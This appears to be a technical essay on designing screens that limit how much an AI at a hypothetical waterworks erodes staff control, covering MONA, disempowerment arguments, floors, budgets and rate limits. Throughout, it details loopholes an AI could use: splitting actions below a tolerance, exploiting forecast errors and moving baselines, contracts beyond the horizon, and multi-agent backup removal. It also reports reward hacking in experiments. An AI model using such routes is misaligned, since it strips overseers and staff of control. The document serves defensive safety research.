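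Training experiments also suggest that short-sightedness reduces performance. *ProCredit* (2026) reports that raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 1 improved agents' task-completion scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The performance loss from short-sighted training may therefore grow as models get larger, though three sizes are limited evidence. Some of this loss wouldn't apply to MONA, which scores each step separately. Discounting gives more credit to successful attempts that take fewer turns, so the models learned to use fewer turns. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also found worse performance when credit for later success reached back across fewer turns, but tried each setting only once.

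MONA moves the long-term planning to the overseer. The proof by Wang and colleagues allows for scores that contain no information about the future, but the overseer's approval is supposed to include that information. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly measures how well the best possible strategy would do after each action, MONA finds a best strategy. If approval measures how well an expert would do after each action, the MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. It can do better than the expert because recognising a good action is often easier than thinking of one.

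*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives this reply some indirect support. Training on whole tasks let agents succeed where the original model had failed even with repeated attempts. The original model already considered the individual actions fairly likely, but it lacked the ability to put a long series of them together. If good steps look reasonable one at a time, an overseer may be able to recognise them. But the paper didn't test training with approval, so this is only a possibility.

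Heath tested imperfect approval by training simple classifiers to recognise intended behaviour and cheating on the grid, then using their judgements as the approval. His best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about whether MONA stays safe with a realistic overseer because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He also trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings once. His 91.5% and 0% figures come from the original researchers' data, so they don't independently confirm the result.

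Lindner said in June 2025 that the method still lacked a realistic demonstration. In the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post, also titled *MONA*, one of the researchers wrote that the core team had moved on to other work. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They also accepted that MONA would rule out some excellent strategies, such as a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder.

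### What the overseer doesn't foresee

The other main objection is that approval brings the overseer's mistakes into the AI's training. This matters less for planned losses than for accidental ones. If the overseer doesn't know that a training lapse would eventually free the AI from being overruled, neither the overseer nor anything else in the AI's training will reward the lapse for that reason. But the same ignorance leaves people unprotected against accidental losses, because the immediate saving is enough to make the lapse attractive.

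An overseer's foresight can be worse than none if it is only partial. In the interview, Filan raises an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that an overseer may correctly predict a good-looking result without seeing that it will come about in a harmful way. The waterworks overseer might foresee much lower wage costs in three years and approve the lapse, without realising that costs will fall because nobody who can run the plant will be left. Approval would then reward the AI for a distant gain that the one-month horizon was supposed to exclude. Lindner agrees that this could happen but thinks overseers will more often miss both the gain and the harm, or notice both.

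This risk increases when approval is made more accurate by checking real or simulated outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model decided loans from each summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, even though training counted only one step. They warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice that a hidden signal leads to high scores and bet accordingly. The town should therefore not base approval on measured savings or on a simulator that predicts them. It can still use records of past staffing problems to teach overseers what to look for, though this would bring some information about outcomes into the training.

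Removing the reward for long-term plans also doesn't guarantee that an AI has none. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that training that rewards only results within a limited period can still produce a model with goals that extend beyond it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that such an AI might use a single step to commit its future behaviour to a long-term goal. At the waterworks, it could do this by installing software that gradually takes over the manual controls. The screen would catch this only if the forecast included what the software would do and the loss exceeded the tolerance within 12 months.

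## How small permitted losses add up

A longer horizon, gentler discounting and a shorter planning range for the AI all fail to stop Case B, in which the staff lose 6 bits in 60 monthly steps. The reason lies in how a total relates to its parts. If $P_t$ is the staff's power at the start of month $t$, then

$$P_0-P_T=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(P_t-P_{t+1}\big).$$

If every monthly loss on the right is zero or less, so is the total on the left. A screen therefore prevents all erosion if it measures power perfectly, allows no loss, compares each result with the present state, covers everything that changes the staff's power, and always has some action that passes. Losses can add up only if at least one of these conditions fails, and a real screen fails several.

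### Tolerance and measurement error

A tolerance of 0.15 bit per action permits a loss of 9 bits over 60 months if the AI takes one action a month. That would leave the staff with 1 bit, or two of the original 1,024 outcomes. To keep the five-year loss within 1 bit, the designer would have to cut the tolerance to about 0.017 bit, so the first action could remove no more than 11 outcomes. This still assumes one action a month, and an AI that takes ten can remove ten times as much. An AI can also split a proposal that fails at 0.3 bit into two halves that both pass.

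Each automation in Case B removes 0.1 bit, but the first removes about 69 outcomes and the sixtieth removes one. Counting lost outcomes instead of bits would therefore make the loss seem to be slowing down.

A tolerance of zero doesn't help if the measurement error is larger than the loss from a single action. Suppose each forecast of a change in power has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 bit. With zero tolerance, half of harmless actions would fail, while an automation that reduces power by 0.1 bit would still pass 31% of the time. If the AI could submit five versions of the same automation, each with an independent error, at least one would pass 84% of the time.

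To refuse only 5% of harmless actions, a designer would have to ignore measured losses below 0.33 bit. About 87% of the automations would then pass, and the staff would lose around 5 bits in 60 months. But if someone compared the end of a year with its beginning, using the same instrument, they would easily detect the year's loss of 1.2 bits, which is six times the standard deviation.

### A baseline that moves

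Case B uses a fresh baseline for each decision, so losses that the tolerance or an error has already let through no longer count. This would do no harm if the tolerance were zero and the measure perfect. Compared with the original 10 bits, even the second automation would fail, because it would leave the staff 0.2 bit short.

Another kind of baseline can hide losses even when the measure is perfect and the tolerance is zero. A designer might compare each action with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose the pump manufacturer plans to withdraw one manual control each month, and the AI removes each control just before the manufacturer would have. Each comparison shows no loss. After 60 months the staff have lost 6 bits, and the screen has not attributed any of that loss to a decision.

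A rule that doesn't blame the AI for losses that were coming anyway may also excuse losses the AI made inevitable. For example, the AI might sign a contract under which the manufacturer withdraws controls from month 13 onwards. A 12-month screen would pass the contract, and the withdrawals would then be part of the baseline for every later decision.

A fixed starting point avoids both problems but creates others. If two operators retired and took the staff below 10 bits, every later action might fail, including harmless ones. If a new well raised the staff's power to 11 bits, the AI could take the extra bit away without any recorded loss. (The next section deals with fixed floors and loss budgets.)

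### Judging an action or a policy

The designer could judge the AI's policy, its rule for choosing actions over time, instead of forecasting each action as if the AI did nothing afterwards. The policy "automate another procedure each month if it saves labour" would fail because it causes a loss of 1.2 bits over 12 months, just as a year of automation submitted as a single plan would fail.

Predicting the AI's next actions isn't quite enough, because those actions depend on what the screen will permit. If the screen refuses the series of automations, the AI can propose just one, which passes with a loss of 0.1 bit. A month later the AI can make the same proposal again, and the forecast will again be wrong only about what the AI asks for next.

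The check has to cover what would happen if the AI took every similar action that the screen would pass for the same reason. Somebody must then decide which actions count as similar. If only valve procedures count, the AI can move on to automating water treatment, and the check won't consider the two together.

### Several agents and shared backups

Suppose 20 AI agents work at the plant, each with its own screen and a tolerance of 0.15 bit a month. Together they are allowed to remove 3 bits a month, so the staff's 10 bits would run out in just over three months. If the agents shared a single tolerance of 0.15 bit, each could remove only 0.0075 bit a month, or about half a percent of the outcomes, which is far too little for the screen to measure.

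Backups cause trouble even when the measure is perfect and the tolerance is zero. Suppose the staff can run the plant from a control room or by hand at the valves. Either method gives them 10 bits, and with neither they have 4. The AI can close the control room in March, because the forecast shows no loss while the hand wheels remain. If it then proposes to remove the hand wheels in April, the forecast shows a loss of 6 bits and the screen blocks the removal.

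So checking the removals in sequence protects the staff from the AI's second step, but not from an accident in the meantime. If each method has a 2% chance of failing within the year, closing the control room raises the expected loss from almost nothing to 0.12 bits, which is still within the ordinary tolerance.

If two agents act in the same month, one on each backup, each forecast assumes that the other backup will remain, so both actions pass and the staff lose 6 bits. The screen could instead assume that the other agent's plan will go ahead, but then it would miss the case where the plant has only one control system and either agent's action would disable it. *The Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin, 2022) illustrates this with the murder of Julius Caesar. If five people stab Caesar at once and any one wound would kill him, each attacker can say that he would have died anyway.

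| What each forecast assumes about the other agent | Each agent removes one of two backups | Each agent disables the only control system |
|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | 0 bits each, both pass | 6 bits each, both fail |
| It goes ahead | 6 bits each, both fail | 0 bits each, both pass |

A screen that calculated both figures and used the larger one would catch either pair, but three agents could still defeat it. Suppose the staff need any two of three control stations to stay in control, and each agent plans to close one. If the others do nothing, closing one station leaves the staff with the two they need. If both others go ahead, the staff have already lost control, so closing the last station causes no further loss.

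It is safer to put all proposals in one queue and compare each with the state that will exist once the approved ones are carried out. The first closure then passes and the second fails. Agents at one waterworks can share a queue, but competing companies would find sharing one much harder.

### The self-torturer

Philosophers have studied the same pattern in a person's own choices. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines someone wearing a device that sends an electric current through their body, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week the wearer may turn the dial up one setting and receive $10,000, but may never turn it back. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so one more step always seems worth taking. At 1,000, the wearer is in so much pain that they would return the $10 million to switch the device off.

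Quinn's answer is to choose an acceptable stopping point at the start and keep to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains that this conflicts with the prevailing theory of rational choice, because the wearer still prefers the next setting after reaching the stopping point. The conflict is less troubling for a screen, because its designer can build in a limit that stays fixed whatever gains are later on offer.

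White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that Quinn's answer explains the mistake only for someone who had a plan. A wearer who never chose a stopping point and took the money every week up to setting 1,000 has still made a mistake, even without breaking a plan. The waterworks screen has the same problem because it has no stopping point either.

White also discusses an answer by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who think the whole series can be irrational even though no single step is. A goal such as a fairly painless life is vague, so no single step defeats it. If they are right, a designer who inspects the 60 automations one by one will find none that should be rejected, so the town needs a check on the whole series. White objects that this account permits the wearer to refuse a step without explaining when refusal makes sense.

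White's own rule allows a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset, whether or not anyone made that plan. According to White, the mistake is to judge each setting against "the shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor". To find where a reasonable plan would stop, White uses a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson. The wearer compares settings far enough apart to feel different, and stops at the highest one that is better than all the earlier ones.

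At the waterworks, the council could compare the results of 0, 12, 24 and 36 automations, and so on. Suppose it thinks the savings from 12 are worth a drop to 8.8 bits, but would rather have no automation than 24 or more. The screen should then refuse the thirteenth automation, although it would remove no more bits than the twelfth. Comparing at wide intervals also makes the losses large enough to measure.

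The rule stops applying when circumstances change in relevant ways that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. That is sensible, but every procedure differs a little from the last, so the town would have to define which changes are relevant. When plans for different periods conflict, White gives priority to the plan that covers the longest period. This would prevent the AI from treating each new year as the start of a new plan.

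### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that slightly increases the current to every victim. No victim can feel the effect of one press, but together the presses cause severe pain. Parfit argues that each torturer acts wrongly and offers two possible reasons: the tiny effects of one press add up to great suffering across a thousand people, or each torturer belongs to a group that together causes severe pain.

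A screen that applied its tolerance to each resident separately would pass an action that took 0.1 bit from each of 5,000 residents, although the losses add up to 500 bits. To judge the combined effect of the 20 agents, the screen would have to check all their proposals together.

Parfit also rejects the assumption that an effect too small to notice can't be a harm or a benefit. If that were true, and "at least as bad as" carried over from one comparison to the next, a thirsty man who had drunk a tenth of a pint would get no relief from the rest if it came in amounts too small to notice. Setting a tolerance can lead to the same error. An automation that passes has still reduced human power by 0.1 bit, and recording that loss as zero makes the total wrong.

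In *What We Together Do*, a later draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to group effects and argued that people should judge their own acts by the expected results, given what they have reason to believe others will do. A screen could apply this to the two backups. Removing one causes a loss of 6 bits if another agent removes the other, so the expected loss exceeds the tolerance once the chance of the other removal is above 2.5%. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, similarly argues that people do wrong when they ignore the risk that their action will cause harm when combined with other people's actions.

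McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, argues that the total harm each torturer causes does not adequately explain why the torturers' acts are wrong. Suppose a thousand people each cause barely noticeable pain to a separate group of a thousand victims. Each causes as much total pain as one of Parfit's torturers, but nobody suffers agony, and the acts seem less wrong. McMahan concludes that the seriousness of a small harm depends partly on the size of the harm it adds to, whether that harm comes from other torturers or from insect bites.

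This suggests that a screen should tolerate smaller losses as people's power shrinks, whatever caused the earlier losses. If retirements have reduced the staff's power from 10 bits to 5, an automation that would remove another 0.1 bit should face a stricter test than it would have at 10.

### Gradual disempowerment

Competition makes small harms harder to stop. Parfit describes fishermen on a shared lake who each catch more by fishing without restraint, whatever the others do. Each barely reduces anyone else's catch, so none holds back, and within a few seasons they can't feed their families.

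Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a comparable argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could permanently lose their influence without any AI trying to seize power, because competition would push them out of the economy, the state and culture:

- **Economy:** AI replaces human workers, and people also lose their part in economic decisions.
- **State:** According to *Position*, a conference version of the argument, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.
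- **Culture:** AI produces more of what people read and watch. Ideas that make people less productive would once have held back the groups that adopted them, but this check disappears when nobody needs human labour.

Each change weakens people's defences against the others. Workers whom nobody needs can't pressure a government by striking. A government with powerful AI can influence culture in ways that make it harder for citizens to organise. A culture that celebrates reliance on AI makes the next replacement easier to accept. People would suffer what *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) calls disenfranchisement, the loss of influence over how civilisation develops, though they might still live comfortably.

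A screen that checks actions one at a time would miss almost all of this loss. Suppose ten million decisions to replace people together reduced humanity's power by 6 bits. The average decision would reduce it by less than a millionth of a bit, which is 1/250,000 of the waterworks tolerance. Each company could also say, perhaps truthfully, that a competitor would have made the same replacement anyway. Wages, votes and protest partly serve as backups for one another, so losing one may appear to reduce human power only slightly while the others remain. Employers and officials also make many of the decisions themselves, and a screen on an AI's actions doesn't cover those.

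Simulations by Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, give the argument some support. Truthful, non-coercive AI systems recommended actions to simulated people, who learned from the results. Small random biases grew through repetition. The AI could change the simulated people's goals drastically even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than that of other factors. The simulated people were simple learning programs, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how strong it is in real life. Mitelut and colleagues suggest fixed limits on AI influence over values, and argue that designers should penalise lost human agency separately from the AI's other objectives.

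Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring disempowerment, limiting AI influence and strengthening human influence. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. (A later section covers measured evidence of lost influence.)

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such a smooth decline is unlikely. In these scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse and people mostly look on, as if society had no part in shaping technology. History suggests that people would fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

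Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has a tradition of worker protection and market regulation, China's government keeps tight control over deployment, and the United States relies more on voluntary rules. Within each country, some people may become attached to AI companions and defend the technology, while others resist it because they feel it threatens their freedom. Permanent disempowerment everywhere would require the same outcome in every country despite these differences.

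The "social singularity" of the title is the point at which people react to the prospect of advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives, so if many people believe that AI will disempower humans, their reactions might help prevent it.

This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as the default future, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep their power. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. The paper doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed.

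Kulveit and colleagues considered revolt but assumed that AI-assisted security forces would contain it, an assumption Jedlička thinks they barely examined. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while strikes, votes and protests still work. People are more likely to resist late if the losses are too small to notice, though public alarm about where those losses lead makes them more likely to act early.

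*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that competition could concentrate power but doubts that it would disempower everyone. Even if wages disappeared, some people would own the companies and machines and receive the income, and governments could tax anything AIs earned. People with money would also still decide which culture sold. Unless AI was misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with what people wanted, a small group of owners and officials would be more likely to end up in control. The essay roughly guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

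Most people would lose power in either case, but a single score for humanity would not show that power had become concentrated. Similarly, the staff's 10 bits would not show whether one manager held every control.

The essay also argues that a few dozen leaders with truthful AI advisers should see the danger and agree to avoid it. Good advice alone wouldn't save Parfit's fishermen, because each would still gain by fishing more. The essay responds that a small group whose members deal with one another repeatedly can sustain cooperation, especially with AI's help. That is plausible for a few governments and leading companies, but less so for the thousands of businesses that use their products. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios, and without them it is hard to judge how strong the competitive pressure would be.

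People can hand over decisions without losing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people do, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. But they need some way to change the arrangement if it goes wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) regards disempowerment as permanent only once people have no realistic way left to regain their influence.

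At month 12 of Case B, the staff still have 8.8 bits of power and could probably reverse the automation themselves. By month 60 they have 4 bits and may need the AI's help to reverse it. A screen that forecasts recovery time as well as power would reject an automation that reduces their power by only 0.1 bit if it also removed their last means of undoing the earlier ones.

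## Keeping a running account with floors, budgets and rate limits

The waterworks screen carries nothing over from one month to the next, so all 60 automations in Case B can pass. The simplest remedy is a floor, a fixed level below which human power may not fall.

### A floor at 8 bits

With a floor $F$, the screen permits an action only if

$$\hat P_k(a)\ \ge\ F\quad\text{for every } k=1,\dots,H.$$

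Suppose the town sets the floor $F$ at 8 bits, or 256 outcomes. The first 20 automations in Case B take the staff from 10 bits to exactly 8. The next would leave 7.9 bits, so the screen rejects it, and rejects it again every month after that. The AI can't get an action past the floor by splitting it into ten parts, because together the parts leave the staff with the same number of bits as the whole action would.

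Random errors also let fewer extra automations through than they did with a fresh baseline each month. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 bit, the twenty-first automation has a 31% chance of passing each month. Once it passes, the next has a 16% chance and the one after that 7%, because each automation lowers the true level further below the floor. About three extra automations pass by month 60, leaving 7.7 bits. With a fresh baseline and no tolerance, the chance would stay at 31% and about 12 would pass.

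Choosing the floor is the harder decision. The council in the previous section thought 12 automations worthwhile and 24 too many, which suggests a floor of 8.8 bits. The floor should also be high enough for the staff to rebuild lost skills without the AI's help.

A floor does not limit losses above it. The AI could remove 2 bits in the first week, and the next retirement would then take the staff below the floor. Keeping the tolerance of 0.15 bit per action would slow this only a little, since 13 actions would use up nearly the whole margin.

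### A loss budget the AI can plan with

A loss budget limits the total loss over a period. The usual mathematical model is a constrained Markov decision process, which has states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states. It also assigns a loss to each action and requires the total loss to stay within a limit.

Many such models limit only the average loss across possible outcomes. If a flood has a 5% chance of occurring, an average budget of 2 bits would let the AI take all 10 bits during the flood, because this adds only 0.5 bit to the average. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) illustrates the flaw with a lottery player who must keep the expected share of time spent broke below 30%. If winning is unlikely enough, the best plan is to squander the winnings, because what happens after a win barely affects the average.

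Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, instead make the limit apply to every possible course of events. They add the remaining budget to the state, so that the AI chooses each action knowing how much it has left. If $d$ is the starting budget, $l_t$ the loss at step $t$ and $\gamma_l$ a discount factor for losses, the remaining budget $z_t$ follows

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-l_t}{\gamma_l}.$$

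If $z_t$ falls below zero, the AI's task cost becomes infinite. In practice, the researchers use a large finite number, so the method only approximates the strict limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods can then handle the problem.

Without discounting ($\gamma_l=1$), each automation subtracts 0.1 from the balance, so a 2-bit budget runs out after 20. Discounting makes later losses count for less, so the unspent balance grows when divided by $\gamma_l$. With $\gamma_l=0.95$, the balance after the first automation is $(2-0.1)/0.95 = 2$, so the AI can continue with Case B without ever reducing its budget. If it used none of its budget for 32 months, its balance would exceed 10 bits, enough to remove all the power the staff have.

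A budget for lasting losses should therefore leave out the discount. It also shouldn't renew automatically. Case B uses 1.2 bits a year, so a budget of 2 bits that renewed every January would never stop it.

A budget is more useful when the AI plans with the remaining balance. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) study limits that must hold at every moment, like the fuel in a car's tank. They prove that a policy that ignores how much it has already used can perform arbitrarily badly, because it must either be too cautious or risk exceeding the limit. The agent only needs to remember a running total. At the waterworks, an AI with 0.1 bit left could save it for the procedure where automation would help most. But the AI with a one-month planning range has no reason to save, so its overseer would have to reward saving.

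Finding the best set of actions within a budget is computationally hard in general. McMahan and Zhu show that it becomes manageable when the amounts counted against the budget have limited precision, such as tenths of a bit. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) adds a useful rule that when two plans earn the same reward, the agent chooses the one that uses less of the budget. Without such a rule, an AI has no reason to avoid a pointless loss that fits within its budget.

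*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) suggests setting a limit very low and raising it slowly until the AI finds a satisfactory plan. This works if catastrophic plans have much more impact than satisfactory ones. If they have at least ten times as much, a hard limit that is just high enough for a satisfactory plan can rise almost tenfold before it permits a catastrophic one. Case B has no such gap, since the harmful series consists of the same small automations as the acceptable one, so the council would have to judge whole series of automations to set the budget.

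### Whether gains should refill the budget

Costs in Sauté RL are never negative, so the budget cannot refill. McMahan and Zhu allow negative costs, which represent refuelling in the car example. If every gain in human power refilled the waterworks budget by the same amount, the balance would be

$$d-(P_0-P_t)\ =\ P_t-(P_0-d).$$

If the staff start at 10 bits and have a 2-bit budget that refills completely, the remaining budget is their margin above 8 bits. The budget is therefore equivalent to a floor at 8 bits.

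It also lets a gain of one kind hide a loss of another. Each month, the AI could add 0.1 bit by offering new treatment settings and remove 0.1 bit by automating manual valve work. After 60 months the account would still show 10 bits of power and an untouched budget, but the staff would have lost 6 bits' worth of the abilities they started with.

A budget that never refills avoids this but counts some losses that don't last. Closing a valve for a month's maintenance uses up budget even though the valve reopens. Measurement errors also use up budget if the account records every apparent loss and ignores every apparent gain. An error with a standard deviation of 0.2 bit then uses up 0.08 bit per harmless action on average, so 25 harmless actions exhaust the budget. But if the account ignored losses below 0.05 bit, the AI could remove 0.3 bit in ten equal parts without using any budget.

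A sensible compromise is to refill the budget only when staff recover an ability that the account lists as lost, and show it by doing the job without the AI. The account must then record which abilities each action removed, as well as how many bits. To limit the effect of random errors, the town can deduct from the budget once a year, based on a direct measurement, but gains and losses of different kinds within the year would then cancel out unless the town measured them separately.

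### A limit on how fast the margin shrinks

Floors and budgets both let the AI use up the whole allowance at once. Engineers who keep robots away from obstacles use a control barrier function to slow the approach. For the waterworks, let $h=P-F$ be the margin above the floor. The rule is

$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\kappa)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\kappa\le1,$$

where $\kappa$ (kappa) is the largest share of the margin that may disappear in one step. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the standard guarantee. If the system starts at or above the floor and every step follows the rule, it never goes below the floor. The reason is simple: taking away a share of a positive margin never makes it negative. But the guarantee assumes that some available action always satisfies the rule.

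With a floor of 8 bits and $\kappa=5\%$, the AI may remove 0.1 bit in the first month, 0.095 in the second and about 0.09 in the third. After 60 months the margin above the floor is $2\times0.95^{60}=0.09$ bit, so the staff have 8.09 bits. This assumes that the AI can automate part of a procedure. If it can only automate whole procedures, and each automation removes 0.1 bit, the first passes and the second fails, so the staff keep 9.9 bits. If unused allowance accumulated, the AI could carry out 19 whole automations by month 60.

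The rule needs its floor. If the designer applied the same 5% limit to power itself, the AI could remove half a bit in the first month, and every automation in Case B would pass. After 60 months, power could have fallen to $10\times0.95^{60}=0.46$ bit, less than a choice between two outcomes.

The designer must define a step as a period of time, not as a single action. A single action that removes 0.3 bit from a 2-bit margin takes 15% of it and fails. If the same loss is split into ten actions of 0.03 bit, each passes because it takes less than 2% of the margin. Comparing the margin at the start and end of each month would catch the total loss.

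A smaller $\kappa$ gives people more time to respond. At 5% a month, the AI could remove 60% of the margin in the 18 months that retraining takes, compared with about 17% at 1%. But Zeng, Li and Sreenath (2021), in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, explain that slower limits more often leave a controller with no permitted action. Their solution is to let the rate vary at a price:

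$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ \omega\,(1-\kappa)\,h(s_t),\qquad \omega\ge0.$$

The controller chooses $\omega$ (omega), and a penalty discourages it from relaxing the rate unnecessarily. Since $\omega$ can't be negative, the floor still holds. For example, if closing a contaminated well would reduce the margin from 1.5 bits to 1.2, an $\omega$ of 0.84 would permit it. The designer must again choose a penalty weight, but a bad choice can affect only how fast power falls toward the floor.

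Forecast errors can still push power below the floor. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) shows that an inaccurate model can let the margin shrink by an extra amount at each step. If that amount is 0.02 bit a month, the 5% rule could let the staff fall below 8 bits after about 35 months. The margin would eventually approach $-0.02/0.05$, or 0.4 bit below the floor. A designer who knows the largest possible error can compensate by setting the screen's floor at 8.4 bits.

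The table compares the rules when each operates alone and forecasts are perfect.

| Rule | Power after Case B | Lowest level allowed after 60 months | Effect of cutting a 0.3-bit action into ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tolerance, one action a month | 4 bits | 1 bit | Fails whole, passes in parts |
| Floor at 8 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits | None |
| 2-bit budget, no discount or refill | 8 bits | 8 bits | None |
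| 2-bit budget, discounted at 0.95 | 4 bits | 0 bits | Costs less if spread over months |
| 5% limit above an 8-bit floor | 8.09 bits, or 9.9 if steps are indivisible | 8.09 bits | None if checked monthly |
| 5% limit on power, no floor | 4 bits | 0.46 bit | Passes either way |

### Which losses to charge to the AI

A floor depends only on how much power people have, but a budget also needs a baseline that separates the AI's effects from everything else. The next table shows the loss measured against each of four possible baselines.

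| Event | Starting state | Current state | AI does nothing this month | Town never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators retired last year, taking 0.5 bit | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An operator will retire next month, taking 0.3 bit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A contract the AI signed two years ago has removed 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The town's new well added 1 bit, and the AI now removes it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
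| The AI's training programme added 1 bit, and the AI now removes it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Using the starting state as the baseline counts retirements against the AI, which can make harmful interference the only permitted action. For example, if staffing is about to drop below the required level because an operator wants to resign, the screen may pass only actions that make resigning harder.

Comparing each action with doing nothing avoids that problem, but it doesn't count losses the AI has already set in motion, and it can even credit the AI for cancelling them. Suppose the AI has moved the manual controls to software, and the staff will lose 6 bits when its licence expires. If the AI renewed the licence but removed 5 bits in some other way, the screen would record a 1-bit improvement.

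The fairest comparison for a budget is the same town as it would be if it had never had the AI, but nobody can observe that. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures people's losses against what they could have achieved without an AI adviser. He acknowledges as a limitation that this baseline stays fixed while people's unaided skills fade with disuse. For the waterworks, that is a reason to base the comparison on staff who had kept practising. If the town instead used what today's staff could do with the AI switched off, the baseline would omit the skills they had already lost. Similar towns without AI could provide a rough estimate.

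### Whether the AI gains by restricting itself

Penalties on an AI's impact have a further problem, called time inconsistency. An AI is time-inconsistent if it would pay now to restrict its own later choices. The cause is visible in the formula for attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, write as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i^*(s,a)-Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

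Here $R(s,a)$ is the task reward, $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i^*$ is the most the AI could achieve on one of $N$ other goals after taking the action. The penalty is large when an action changes how much the AI could achieve on those goals.

Suppose one of those other goals is draining the reservoir. The AI isn't trying to do this, but each month's pump settings change how fast it could, so it receives a 1-point penalty each month. If it locked itself out of the drain valve for a year, it would receive a single 3-point penalty, and the pump settings would no longer affect how fast it could drain the reservoir. Its total penalty for the year would fall from 12 points to 3, which rewards the AI for giving up an action it was never going to take.

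This trick works because $Q_i^*$ is calculated as if the AI will make the best use of its available actions, so removing some of those actions changes the penalty. The monthly comparison with doing nothing isn't the cause, since the trick can also work when the baseline is the starting state or a world in which the AI never acted. A penalty that depended only on the state of the world would be an ordinary reward, which gives the AI no such reason to restrict itself. But the distinction depends partly on how we describe the situation, because a locked valve is also a state of the world.

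A hard limit on the AI's own abilities would have the same weakness, since the AI could restrict itself so that its later actions fall within the limit. A screen on human power mostly avoids this. If it measures what people could do with the AI switched off, the AI's promises about its own behaviour don't affect the result. If the measure includes the AI's help, those promises can change the result, often in a useful way. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI would make binding commitments when it could, because people can plan better if they know how it will respond.

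Resetting the baseline each month makes a hard screen inconsistent in another way, because it rejects a year of automation as one plan but permits the same steps separately. Chong and colleagues describe the general remedy for constrained problems, which is to hold later decisions to what is left of the original limit. A plan that is best at the start then remains best later. For a budget, this means including the remaining amount in the state, while a fixed floor needs no adjustment.

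### When every action fails

Heitzig and Potham raise the main objection to strict limits, which is that sometimes no action can satisfy the limits. This can happen when people lose power for reasons unrelated to the AI.

After 18 automations, the staff have 8.2 bits. Two operators then retire unexpectedly, which lowers the total to 7.7. Training replacements takes 18 months, so every forecast for the next 12 months is below the floor. The screen therefore rejects every option, including doing nothing and starting the training.

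A rule that long-term power must never fall is even easier to break, because bad luck alone can break it. If a pump has a 10% chance of failing, the long-term score already reflects that risk, but the score still drops if the pump fails, whatever the AI does.

Chong and colleagues discuss a similar case devised by Moshe Haviv. A decision-maker must spend no more than 12.5% of the time in bad states, but has a 50% chance of entering a part of the system where that share is always 20%. If the limit must hold in every possible course of events, no policy can meet it. They conclude that a constraint should cover only the consequences of decisions.

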